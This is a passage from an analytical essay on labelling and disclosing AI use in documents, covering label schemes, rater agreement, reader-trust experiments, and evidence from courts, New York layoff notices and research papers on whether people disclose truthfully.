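| Google DeepMind | How much AI did | Collaboration | Essentially autonomous |
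| China | Strength of the evidence | Confirmed, possible or suspected | Confirmed, possible or suspected |

The schemes that account for AI's share of the work or human review mostly give the unread draft the stronger label. China's grade depends on the file, so if the engineer pastes the text into the firm's own template and the metadata is lost, the label might drop from confirmed to possible or suspected, even though the AI did just as much of the work.

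Even a single scheme can allow two labels for the same document. The first EU draft listed AI-generated articles as fully AI-generated, but AI summaries of human-written text as AI-assisted. The unread draft could fit either category because it is a new report that also summarises human records. Under the final icons, neither "AI modified" nor "AI generated" fits the signed report well. The first suggests that the engineer wrote it and AI altered it, when the reverse is true, and the second leaves out the engineer's new conclusion.

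A reader could not learn about the soil value from any of the grades. A list of tasks might include it, if the engineer wrote under data analysis: "AI ran the stability calculation. I replaced one soil value and reran it." That entry takes longer to read than "moderate", but a homeowner could show it to another engineer and ask whether the new value is right.

### Would two people choose the same grade?

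One way to find out is to give several people the same edit log and ask each of them to grade the document. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, because people who use one grade most of the time will often agree by chance. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of documents on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two editors each label 80 of 100 articles "AI modified" and the other 20 "AI generated", and they agree on 80 articles. That sounds good, but they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Kappa is only 0.375, which is poor for a label that is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere.

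The user tests behind the EU icons measured whether people noticed, understood and trusted the icons. They did not measure whether two deployers would put the same icon on the same content, and Rochester's guidelines report no agreement test either. WITNESS's warning about inconsistent labels is therefore a prediction rather than a measurement, though the wording of the schemes makes it plausible.

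People could disagree about how to apply Rochester's levels. Using AI as an "ideation partner" is minimal, while "argument ideation and refinement" is moderate, so a historian who spends an afternoon discussing a thesis with a chatbot could honestly choose either. The university also expects each discipline to supply its own examples, which should help colleagues in one department agree but might make "moderate" mean different things in history and in chemistry.

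Narrower questions are probably easier to answer consistently. Two producers may disagree about whether a song is mostly AI but agree that AI generated the drums. Task lists still require thresholds, because someone has to decide whether AI pitch correction counts as AI vocals. But a disagreement about the vocals doesn't affect the entry for the drums.

### Why fewer grades can tell people more

Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, argue on economic grounds that more detail is not always better, even when people can apply it consistently. When taking part is voluntary and costs something, people with middling results may stay out if grades are exact but join if grades are coarser. If they stay out, the public learns nothing specific about them.

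In a hypothetical scheme, a certifier scores publishers from 0 to 100 on how well they check AI-written text. The scores are spread evenly, and each publisher knows its own. Certification costs as much as 40 points of reputation are worth, and the public judges each uncertified publisher by the average score of all uncertified publishers.

If the certifier publishes exact scores, a publisher with a score of 80 is left with 40 after the cost of 40. The average score of publishers below 80 is also 40, so only publishers above 80 apply. If the certifier instead announces only a pass for scores of 50 or more, the public treats every publisher that passes as a 75 and every publisher without a pass as a 25. A publisher that passes is left with 35 after the cost, which is more than 25, so every publisher that can pass applies.

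| What the certifier publishes | Publishers certified | Public's estimate if certified | Public's estimate if not | Typical error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 20% | The exact score | 40 | 21 points |
| Pass at 50 | 50% | 75 | 25 | 14 points |

The typical error, measured as the root mean square across all publishers, falls by about a third even though the certifier reveals less about each publisher it certifies. The result depends on the cost. If the cost were 20 points instead of 40, 60% of publishers would accept exact scores and the typical error would be 7 points, well below the error under this pass mark. Harbaugh and Rasmusen show that the best coarse scheme still beats exact grading, but it may need several grades, and pass-fail is best only in some circumstances.

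Deployers who label AI content must spend time sorting it, and the labels may also lose them customers. Cooley saw the EU's two categories as a burden, which could have kept some deployers from signing the voluntary code. Dropping the categories made signing less burdensome, which may have been worth some loss of detail.

But coarse labels can also put people off, as "Made with AI" did with photographers who had made only small edits. A musician who used AI only to clean up a recording may welcome a credit saying AI was used in post-production but refuse a label that calls the song AI-made. A coarse label appeals to people when it makes them look better than an exact one would, but they may refuse it when it makes them look worse.

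The argument also assumes that someone other than the publisher assigns the grade. Under the EU code, deployers choose their own icons and decide whether their review was good enough that they need no icon. In the example, a publisher with a score of 30 could therefore give itself a passing grade.

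## Do readers judge better when they are told more?

Even a consistently applied label is useful only if it leads readers to rely more on sound work and less on faulty work, which researchers call calibrated trust. Most experiments on AI disclosure instead measure whether average trust rises or falls, which can't distinguish a disclosure that helps readers from one that only makes them wary.

Suppose readers see 50 sound articles and 50 faulty ones, and decide whether to rely on each. The figures in the table are invented.

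| | Rely on sound articles | Rely on faulty articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Disclosure makes readers warier of everything | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Disclosure helps readers find faults | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Average trust falls by ten points in both of the last two rows. Readers who become warier of everything reject five more faulty articles and five more sound ones, while readers who get better at finding faults reject ten more faulty articles and no more sound ones.

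### One line or a paragraph

*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of extra detail. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute and analysed results from 34, excluding six who had not noticed or read a disclosure. Each person read twelve short articles on politics and lifestyle over three sessions. ChatGPT had either lightly edited a real news article or written most of a new one based on it.

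Nobody saw a disclosure in the first session. In the other two sessions, 16 readers saw a single line, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other 18 saw a paragraph that listed the AI's tasks, said that a human had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. After each article, readers could spend a token to see its source, and after each session they decided whether to subscribe to the outlet.

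| Measure | No disclosure | One line | Detailed | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% | Detailed lower than none, for mostly AI-written articles only |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 | Detailed higher than none for politics; one line higher than none for mostly AI-written lifestyle articles |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 | Detailed lower than both others |
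| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 | None |

The overall fall in subscriptions from 50% to 28% narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.059. If disclosure made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time, and the usual threshold is 5%. For articles that AI had mostly written, the rate under detailed disclosure was 22%, and that fall was significant. Source-checking differed significantly between some conditions, but not between one-line and paragraph-long disclosures, so there is only weak evidence that detail prompts more checking than a flag does.

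The order of the sessions is a bigger problem. Because everyone started without disclosures, any change that came from getting used to the experiment could look like an effect of disclosure. Readers believed their tokens were limited, so they had a reason to save them early on. Eight said they spent a token because they had reached the last article, and four because they wanted to see how the system worked. Some of the extra checking in later sessions would probably have happened without disclosures.

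The comparison between one line and a paragraph avoids this problem, since both appeared in the later sessions, but it involves very few people. The subscription rates were 44% (14 of 32 decisions) in the one-line group and 28% (10 of 36) in the paragraph group. Three more subscriptions in the paragraph group would have halved the gap.

The paragraph also differed from the single line in content. For lightly edited articles, the line mentioned only an extra layer of editing just before publication, while the paragraph mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking, so its readers may have concluded that AI had done more. Only the paragraph promised human review. The experiment can't show whether readers were responding to the amount of detail, the longer list of AI tasks or the promise of review. Newsrooms combine these elements too. Most of the disclosures in a field test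 described in Trusting News' *New research* mentioned review by a journalist.

Of the 34 people, 22 preferred the detailed version, 11 preferred the single line, and one said it depended on how much AI had done. Those who preferred detail valued knowing what the AI did and having somewhere to report errors. Six people thought readers would probably skip such a long text, and some compared it to a cookie notice.

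### The penalty for disclosing

Other experiments find that even a short disclosure can reduce trust. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, and in every one, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports that students' trust in a professor who used AI for grading fell by 16%, investors' trust in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI fell by 18%, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. Schilke and Reimann found that trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed its output. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

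They attribute the loss to legitimacy, meaning that people think someone who uses AI isn't doing the job the way it should be done. If so, the penalty is for the person's conduct at least as much as for the quality of the work, and it may shrink as AI use becomes normal.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, tested whether the penalty grows with AI's share of the writing. In their experiment, 261 people in Japan read texts and rated the authors. The researchers then told them what percentage of the text AI had supposedly generated or edited, from 0% to 100%, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. As the stated share rose, ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence, care and likability all fell.

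AI had actually written every text, with light proofreading, and the researchers had highlighted sentences at random. The stated percentage was therefore unrelated to quality. Even so, in 132 comments, readers who had already rated the same texts without knowing about the AI complained of mechanical or unnatural style.

Readers' reactions also depended on the kind of writing, and trust fell furthest for personal messages, such as a letter to a friend in hospital. With factual writing, readers most often complained about the author's credibility and expertise. One reader found it hard to trust an author's judgement without knowing whether the author had "actually verified that information". For a document like the retaining-wall report, a verification statement would address that complaint better than a percentage.

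The wording of a label matters too. In *Are all uses of AI created equal?*, Merle, Schneider and Krueger (2026) showed 415 Americans a short fashion story, presented as either a Reuters article or a company blog post, with one of three labels. Readers rated the story's credibility at 5.0 out of 7 when it was labelled "AI-influenced", 4.4 for "AI-assisted" and 3.9 for "AI-generated". The label did not significantly affect how credible they found the source. A footnote explained the terms, so some readers may have had good reason to rate the story differently depending on how they were told it was made. But a publisher could raise a story's rating by more than a point by choosing "influenced" over "generated", without changing the story, which is a good reason to define these terms.

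Greater knowledge of AI may soften these reactions. In the Japanese experiment, readers with higher AI literacy were more tolerant of AI's involvement. But Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* reports that the American researchers were surprised by how little AI literacy mattered.

Results from news and public information are also mixed. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, tested disclosures of different AI tasks on 683 people, and each one lowered the perceived trustworthiness of news, by varying amounts. But *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, found that bylines crediting AI made no significant difference to credibility if readers saw them from the start. Disclosure may also affect how much readers remember. In a study of 1,500 people reading public health messages, Long,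 Oyewole and colleagues (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found that those who knew from the start that AI had written the messages retained 17% less information, which is a drawback when the message is sound.

AI use usually hurts a source's reputation more when others discover it than when the source discloses it. In both of the last two experiments, readers who learned of the AI use only afterwards thought less of the source. Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when a third party exposed their AI use than when they admitted it themselves. But people who expect not to be caught still have a motive to stay silent, because admitting AI use also lowers trust.

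The penalty may be justified, since readers should trust AI-assisted work less if it is less reliable on average. But in the earlier example of 1,000 court filings, a flag should lower a judge's confidence in a filing by only about 2%. Falls of 16% to 20% look excessive by comparison, although trust scores don't translate directly into fault rates, and real fault rates may differ from those invented for the example.

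### When some of the claims are false

Researchers can only test whether readers judge better by showing them both true and false material. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, did this with 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each person saw 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim and a human-made or AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, one saw a label on every AI-generated image, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

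The researchers set out three possible effects in advance. If labels made people think harder in general, they would judge all posts better. If labels made them think harder only about the labelled posts, they would judge those better. If people took a label as a sign of falsehood, they would believe labelled posts less and unlabelled posts more, whether or not the claims were true.

The results mostly fit the third. People rejected false claims with AI-generated images 84.9% of the time with labels and 82.1% without. But with labels, they were also more likely to reject true claims with AI-generated images and to believe false claims with human-made ones. Their judgement of true claims with human-made images stayed the same.

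Signal detection theory offers a way to combine these changes into one measure of how well people tell true from false:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of true claims a person believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts each share into a position on a normal curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores zero, however trusting or suspicious they are. If relying on an article counts as believing it, readers in the table of 100 articles score 0.52 without a disclosure, 0.51 if the disclosure makes them warier of everything, and 1.05 if it helps them find faults.

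Participants scored 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person with no general leaning towards belief or disbelief who scores 0.47 believes 59% of true claims and 41% of false ones. At 0.41, the figures are 58% and 42%. The difference is tiny and barely statistically significant. The labels do not appear to have helped people tell true claims from false ones, but there is only weak evidence that they did harm.

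The design also meant that a correct label gave no indication of whether a claim was true, because half the claims with AI-generated images were true, as were half of those with human-made images. The researchers could not find enough true claims with AI-generated images on fact-checking websites, so they rewrote captions to get them. Those websites focus on false claims, so the shortage doesn't show how common true claims with AI-generated images are elsewhere. If, on real platforms, claims with AI-generated images are false more often than those with human-made images, relying on labels would work better there than it did in the experiment.

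Lin and Zhang got a stranger result with text in *Visible sources and invisible risks*. They asked 433 people in China to rate eight popular science posts on food and health, four correct and four false. GPT-4 had written all eight, and a random selection carried a red warning that the content was AI-generated. The warning lowered the credibility of correct posts by about 0.2 on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. If it had made readers verify the posts carefully, only the false ones should have lost credibility, while general suspicion should have hurt both.

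Lin and Zhang suggest that the label makes false posts that sound factual more credible because some readers see machines as objective, and makes correct posts less credible because they lack a human expert. A simpler possible explanation is that the label made readers less sure of their own judgement. Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to select correct posts that people found credible and false posts that people mostly doubted, so less certainty would move ratings of both towards the middle, which is what the study found. In either case, the label made readers' trust match the posts' accuracy less closely. The data are from spring 2024, and Chinese readers' attitudes to AI may have changed since.

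### What readers assume about unlabelled work

People find posts without a credibility warning more believable when other posts carry one, even after researchers have explained how the labelling works. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier research on this "implied truth effect". In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment, false claims with human-made images seem to have become more believable in a similar way. Some misleading content needs no AI label, such as a genuine photograph with a false caption or the looped clip of President Biden.

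Readers also tend to assume that unlabelled work was made by humans. People who read Long and colleagues' health messages without a disclosure did not suspect AI, perhaps because the messages were of professional quality. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people looking at unlabelled art tended to credit the works they liked to humans, whether or not a human had made them. If readers associate AI with poor work, they are least likely to suspect undisclosed AI use when the content is well made.

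A false "no" may help a writer who used AI even more than silence does. AI wrote every report in the experiment by Nakano and colleagues, but some readers were assured that a text contained no AI writing. Those readers left 58 comments, and many of them thought more highly of the author because of the assurance. One called a report's author intelligent, capable and sincere.

A label's effect may also depend on how common readers think AI content is. In an experiment described in the EEG paper, Jakesch and colleagues showed people identical human-written Airbnb profiles and attributed them to either a human or AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. This suggests that the penalty might fade if readers came to expect AI everywhere, though a flag would then give them little information.

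### Detail on demand

A short notice with more detail available might suit both people who want the detail and people who won't read it. Fifteen participants in Prajod and colleagues' study suggested something like this, including eight of the 11 who preferred a single line.

Kusters, Prajod and colleagues (2026), in *More Human or More AI?*, compared four ways of telling 32 participants how news articles were made. The formats were a paragraph of text, a timeline arranged by who did each step, a timeline arranged by task, and a simple chatbot that answered a menu of questions. Participants rated the chatbot best for in-depth information but hardest to understand. They also spent longer on it, 150 seconds on average including the time to answer the survey, compared with 110 to 116 for the other formats.

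Participants usually recognised whether a person or AI had done most of the work, but the format influenced their answers. The timeline arranged by who did each step made articles written mostly by people seem more AI-made. The timeline arranged by task made articles written mostly by AI seem more human than the paragraph or the chatbot did. A publisher could therefore make AI's role look larger or smaller by choosing how to arrange an accurate diagram.

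LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, tested records that viewers could open to see an image's sources, prompts, purpose and AI-altered areas. Fifteen viewers looked at posts about the conflict between the US and Iran. For a generated image of a world leader, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.5 out of 5, but their trust in the image's authenticity at only 1.7. LeeYouk and Karahalios argue that lower trust can be the right result. That seems correct for a fabricated news picture, and counting every fall in trust as harm would misclassify such cases. But the study had no comparison group that saw a plain flag, so the extra detail may have played no part in the low trust rating.

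The records were not always dependable. LeeYouk and Karahalios also gave 15 creators the same briefing on a fully generated picture of an airstrike and asked which AI technique it involved. Nine chose scene simulation. The other six were split among four other techniques, and one of them chose audio cleanup, which does not apply to a still image. Two creators picked at random would have agreed only 36% of the time. For another picture, three creators attached links to AI chats about different tasks. Consistency matters even more for the details readers can open than for icons, because readers who open a record will probably assume it is right.

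Neither experiment shows how many people would open the details without being prompted. LeeYouk and Karahalios gave viewers a checklist that included opening the records, and Kusters and colleagues asked questions about each disclosure. Hardly anyone clicked on Meta's label. People deciding whether to sue a builder would surely open the details more often, but nobody has measured how much more often.

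### Does detail harm trust or prompt useful checking?

The results from Prajod and colleagues fit two explanations. A longer account of what AI did may reduce trust by giving readers more to dislike, so fewer subscribe. Or it may prompt useful checking, because readers who know that AI helped assemble the facts have a reason to look at the source. Both could be true of the same reader, who might check the source and still not subscribe.

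The first explanation has more support, since disclosures lowered trust in many experiments where the work was equally good with and without them. The extra source checks are poor evidence for the second explanation. In interviews, 22 people said they had used tokens out of interest in the topic, and 19 mentioned trust. Each token also revealed only the source's logo and headline, which could rarely expose a mistake in the article, and the researchers had not planted any errors for readers to find.

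Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short disclosures, which held up better on trust and subscriptions. That makes sense for an outlet that wants to keep its readers' trust, but it doesn't show that short disclosures help readers judge. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026) raises the concern that a long disclosure could become a "dark pattern", a design that misleads its users, if people see a block of text and assume without reading it that the outlet is being open. They would then trust the outlet more without good reason.

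A better experiment would combine Höltervennhoff and colleagues' mixture of true and false material with Prajod and colleagues' levels of detail. Every reader would see both sound and faulty articles, with the disclosures in random order. Only some disclosures of each length would mention human review, so that researchers could separate the effect of length from that of review. The disclosures would also have to be true. If a disclosure said that someone had checked the facts, the article would have had that check and would contain fewer errors as a result. Otherwise readers could not use the disclosures to judge how much to trust each article.

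Half the readers would be able to open the full source and find the errors there, and half would not. If detail merely harms trust, reliance on sound and faulty articles should fall by similar amounts in both groups. If detail prompts useful checking, reliance should fall mainly for faulty articles, and mainly among readers who can open the source. If reliance fell mainly for faulty articles in both groups, readers would be learning from the disclosure itself.

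The experiment would need about 350 independent decisions with each kind of disclosure to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60% in reliance on sound articles. Prajod and colleagues had 36 subscription decisions under detailed disclosure, from 18 people.

The same design would work for readers with more at stake than a news subscription. Researchers could give solicitors expert reports on collapsed walls, put a soil value from the wrong borehole in some of the reports, and vary what the engineer disclosed. They could then count how many solicitors opened the laboratory sheets and how many relied on a faulty report.

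## Do people disclose truthfully?

Researchers can make sure that every disclosure in an experiment is true, but solicitors reading a real expert report have to rely on whoever wrote it. A Canadian court, New York's labour department and thousands of scientific journals have all asked people to report their use of AI, and very few have said they used it. Some of those who reported nothing had innocent reasons, though their share probably differs across the three cases.

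### Three or four declarations

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), from Canada's Federal Court, updates a notice from December 2023. It requires a declaration in the first paragraph of any document that was prepared for litigation and includes AI-generated content. No declaration is needed if AI only suggested changes for a person to consider and make. The test is whether AI's role resembles that of a co-author. The notice excludes expert reports because the court expects experts to disclose AI use under their own code of conduct.

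Justice Alan Diner said in November 2024 that the Federal Court had received two declarations of AI use, in a year when it expected 24,000 cases (Schmitz, 2024, *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure*). Chief Justice Paul Crampton later put the 2024 total at "only three or four" out of almost 28,000 filings (National Magazine, *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*). Immigration cases alone numbered more than 24,000, so these "filings" are probably cases, most of which involve several documents. The *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (CBA, 2025) put the count at four or five by May 2025, although over half of those at a recent immigration law meeting had said they used AI.

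Crampton suggested three explanations: lawyers aren't using AI to draft submissions, they don't know about the rule, or they are ignoring it. The first is somewhat plausible, because lawyers who raise their hands at a conference to say they use AI may use it only for emails or grammar. But if AI had written part of just 1% of the filings, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

Ignorance probably explains more. The court posted videos about the rule, and the English one had just over 400 views when Schmitz wrote about it a few days later. Lawyers who had read the notice could also misunderstand it. The notice exempts AI recommendations, but Diner says in the video that a lawyer who asks AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that the cases exist. At the May 2025 meeting, the intellectual property lawyers' representative was still asking when lawyers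 had to make a declaration.

At least one person knew the rule and did not follow it. In July 2025 the Federal Court found that Munchang Choi, who was representing himself in an employment dispute, had learned of the notice from an earlier decision. He admitted using AI for his new submissions but still had not provided a declaration. The judge ordered him to pay $500 and removed his motion record from the file (Schofield, 2025, *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*).

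### New York's unticked box

Employers planning large layoffs in New York must notify the state under its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Since March 2025, the form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers who tick it must name the technology. After a little more than a year, none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) gave the same figure in February, so National Law Review's May total may be out of date. The companies that filed include Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have talked about adopting AI tools.

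If automation had contributed to layoffs at 2% of the 160 companies, and all had answered honestly, there is a 96% chance that at least one would have ticked the box. So either the true share is very low or some companies are leaving the box empty when they should tick it.

A very low share is more believable here than in the Canadian case. A company that adopts AI can cut jobs in the same year for unrelated reasons, and employers' notices mention bankruptcies, lost contracts and relocations. Nobody has an independent estimate of how many of these layoffs AI caused, so there is nothing to compare the zero with.

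Employers can also leave the box empty in good faith, because the form doesn't make clear what counts as automation, or whether automation must be the only cause or just one of several. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, describe the checkbox as mandatory, but the legislature has not amended the Act to require it. National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether they have to answer. One bill would impose penalties of up to $10,000 a day on employers that wilfully fail to give notice of job losses from automation.

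### Research papers

Researchers can compare disclosure rates with AI use estimated from the text of published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed AI writing help. The rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but they estimated that about 40 papers still showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

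Detector error can't explain most of that gap. He and Bu's method estimates the amount of AI text across a large group of papers, and it can mistake formulaic or non-native English for AI writing. But 39 of every 40 apparent cases would have to be false alarms for error to account for the whole gap. Three other detection methods showed similar trends.

Other explanations are stronger. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for them just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system. Many journals exempt copyediting from disclosure, and the method can't distinguish a paragraph that AI polished from one it wrote. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, but some policies may have been too recent to affect the papers in the sample.

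Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with a policy. This is not good evidence that policies work, because about 70% of papers would be in such journals if papers were spread evenly across journals.

Authors disclose AI use far more often when they are asked about it while preparing their paper. The table covers journals and two computer science conferences, EMNLP and ICLR.

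| Papers | Share disclosing AI use | How authors were asked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles in Web of Science, 2024 | 0.06% | Varied by journal | *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) |
| Engineering articles, 2024 | 1.1% | Varied; one publisher, Elsevier, asks for a separate declaration | *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) |
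| Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% | As above | As above |
| Accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 40% | Checklist or main text | Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* |
| Submitted to ICLR 2026 | 64% | Separate section encouraged | Mohapatra and Pruthi |
| Sample of ICLR 2027 submissions | 159 of 160 | Separate section mandatory | Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* |

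The remaining ICLR 2027 paper mentioned AI only as part of its method, and none of the 160 claimed to have used no AI. Computer scientists may use AI more than other researchers and admit it more readily, and AI use also grew between the two ICLR conferences. Even so, the differences are so large that many journal authors who say nothing about AI use are probably silent because they never had to answer a direct question.

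A high disclosure rate doesn't mean the disclosures are accurate. Mohapatra and Pruthi found an identical statement in 95 ICLR 2026 submissions with no authors in common. It says that AI only polished the language and had no part in the ideas or experiments. That could be true of all 95 papers, but an AI-text detector flagged the statement itself as AI-generated. Of all ICLR 2026 disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned code.

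### The price of silence

A person who cares only about the consequences will disclose AI use when

*c* < *p* × *s*

where *c* is the cost of disclosing, *p* is the chance of being caught after staying silent, and *s* is the sanction. The cost includes the time it takes to write the disclosure, the closer scrutiny that may follow and the loss of trust found in many of the experiments on readers.

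In June 2025, the Federal Court ordered a lawyer in *Hussein* to personally pay $100 in costs for not declaring his use of AI (Federal Court, 2025). Crampton called it the court's first personal costs sanction on a lawyer for undeclared AI use. The lawyer had relied on several cases that did not exist, and admitted using AI only after four directions from the court. The judge wrote that "the real issue" was the failure to declare AI rather than its use.

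If a lawyer expects a 2% chance of being caught, a $100 sanction has an expected cost of $2. At $300 an hour, $2 covers 24 seconds of work, barely enough to type the declaration. If declaring cost more than $100, even a lawyer certain to be caught would save money by staying silent.

The order may deter lawyers more than this suggests, because a published ruling can damage their reputations. There were also reasons to keep the amount low. The lawyer had apologised and had not charged his clients for the work. The money would go to the opposing party, the government, which the judge thought had made matters worse by not responding to the court.

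Canadian courts have ordered lawyers to pay much larger sums over invented cases. Alberta's Court of Appeal ordered a lawyer to pay $17,550 in 2026, according to Practice Source's *Lawyer in Canada Faces Costs Award of $CN17,550.00*, and Wilson (2026) reports a larger order in *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law*. These orders give lawyers good reason to check citations, but they do little to encourage declarations, because a lawyer who declares AI use and still cites an invented case can expect a penalty too. The *s* in the inequality should therefore include only the extra penalty for not declaring AI use.

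The chance of being caught also depends on the quality of the work. The court discovered the AI use in *Hussein* because the cited cases were fake. A lawyer who uses AI and checks every citation is very unlikely to be caught, and so has almost no financial reason to declare it. A careless lawyer faces a higher risk but may not realise it, having not checked the citations.

Leysen and colleagues measured one possible penalty for disclosing AI use in research. They took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, changed only the AI-use statement and had six AI models review the versions. No model's ratings differed significantly between papers that reported no AI use and those that reported AI help with writing, code or research. But all six gave lower average ratings when the statement said AI had done everything, and three gave significantly lower ratings when it said an AI agent had planned and run the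 experiments.

They then simulated a conference in which one AI reviewer made every decision. For the models with a significant penalty, a second review rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers when the agent's work was disclosed than when it wasn't. Real conferences use several reviewers and a person to weigh their views, so the actual effect may be much smaller. Still, a researcher who relied heavily on an agent has a reason to write that AI "helped" with the experiments, which could describe almost any share of the work.

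The inequality leaves out conscience and habit. ICLR 2026 did not strictly enforce disclosure, yet 64% of submissions included a disclosure. Most of these reported help with editing, which does authors little harm to admit.

### Why silence doesn't give people away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out an argument, known as unravelling, that would make disclosure rules unnecessary. Suppose five engineers have used AI to write reports, and have checked 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the AI's figures. Disclosure is free, clients can verify any claim, and they assume that an engineer who says nothing has checked the average share for the silent group.

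If all five engineers stay silent, clients assume that each checked 50%. The two who checked more than that gain by saying so. The average among the other three is then 25%, so the engineer who checked half also gains by disclosing. That lowers the average to 12.5%, which gives the engineer who checked a quarter a reason to disclose. Only the engineer who checked nothing stays silent, and clients can infer from the silence that nothing was checked.

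The argument fails if clients can't verify the claims. An engineer who checked nothing can then claim to have checked everything, so clients have no reason to believe anyone who says it, and careful engineers gain nothing by saying it. Academics have noticed this weakness in their own disclosures. In *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026), several described disclosure as an honour system, and one said "there is no proof in any sense".

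Unravelling also fails when readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose. It starts with people who have good news, which for a judge wary of AI is that a lawyer didn't use it. Canada's rule doesn't require lawyers to say they didn't use AI, and they would struggle to prove it. A lawyer who used AI and says nothing therefore looks the same to the judge as one who didn't use it.

In the earlier example of 1,000 filings, 600 lawyers used AI. If only six of them declare it, 594 of the 994 silent lawyers also used AI, which is 59.8%, compared with 60% of all lawyers. A judge who knows this should treat a silent filing as average, with a 3.2% chance of a serious fault. If the six are typical of AI users, each of their filings has a 4% chance of a serious fault. The lawyers who declared their AI use as the rule requires therefore look slightly worse than those who said nothing. The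 gap is probably wider in practice because readers tend to assume that unlabelled work was done without AI.

Because ICLR's section is mandatory, authors who want to hide their AI use have to write something false. Some people who would leave out an optional section may not be willing to do that. The lack of "no AI" claims in the 2027 sample is consistent with this, but it would also occur if every author had used AI and didn't mind saying so.

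### Do detailed forms make people more honest?

Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked 31 academics to write an AI disclosure for one of their own papers, first unaided and then with a form called DAISY. The form asks how much AI contributed to each of six activities, such as coding, drafting and figures, and has fields for the tools used and the human review. It turns the answers into a statement that the author can edit.

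The researchers scored each statement on whether it included six items that publishers ask for, such as the tool's name and where in the paper the author used it. The average score was 1.90 without the form, 4.42 with it, and 4.19 after authors edited the form's output. Only 16% of statements written without the form included the location in the paper, compared with 81% of those from the form.

Everyone used the form second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from having already thought about the question. The form also prompts people for the same items the researchers scored. Most importantly, the score measures only how complete a statement is. Nobody compared the statements with records of what the authors had done, so a detailed false statement could score six out of six.

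One pair of statements suggests that the form can correct an inaccurate disclosure. Without the form, an author wrote that ChatGPT had helped with grammar and that the authors had written all the content. With the form, the same author reported that AI had also drafted or rewritten text in a few places and produced or revised several figures or tables. Another participant had thought no disclosure was necessary until they read the questions and thought of AI translation and grammar tools. People also forget what AI contributed; in an earlier experiment that the researchers describe, people who had worked with AI often misremembered a week later which ideas and sentences were their own.

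A form is less likely to change the mind of someone who intends to hide something. In the design sessions for DAISY, one academic planned to "keep it high level" and another would mention AI only if its contribution was substantial. One participant in the later study edited the generated statement to make it "safer". These were practice statements that no editor would read, so people may be more guarded in a real submission.

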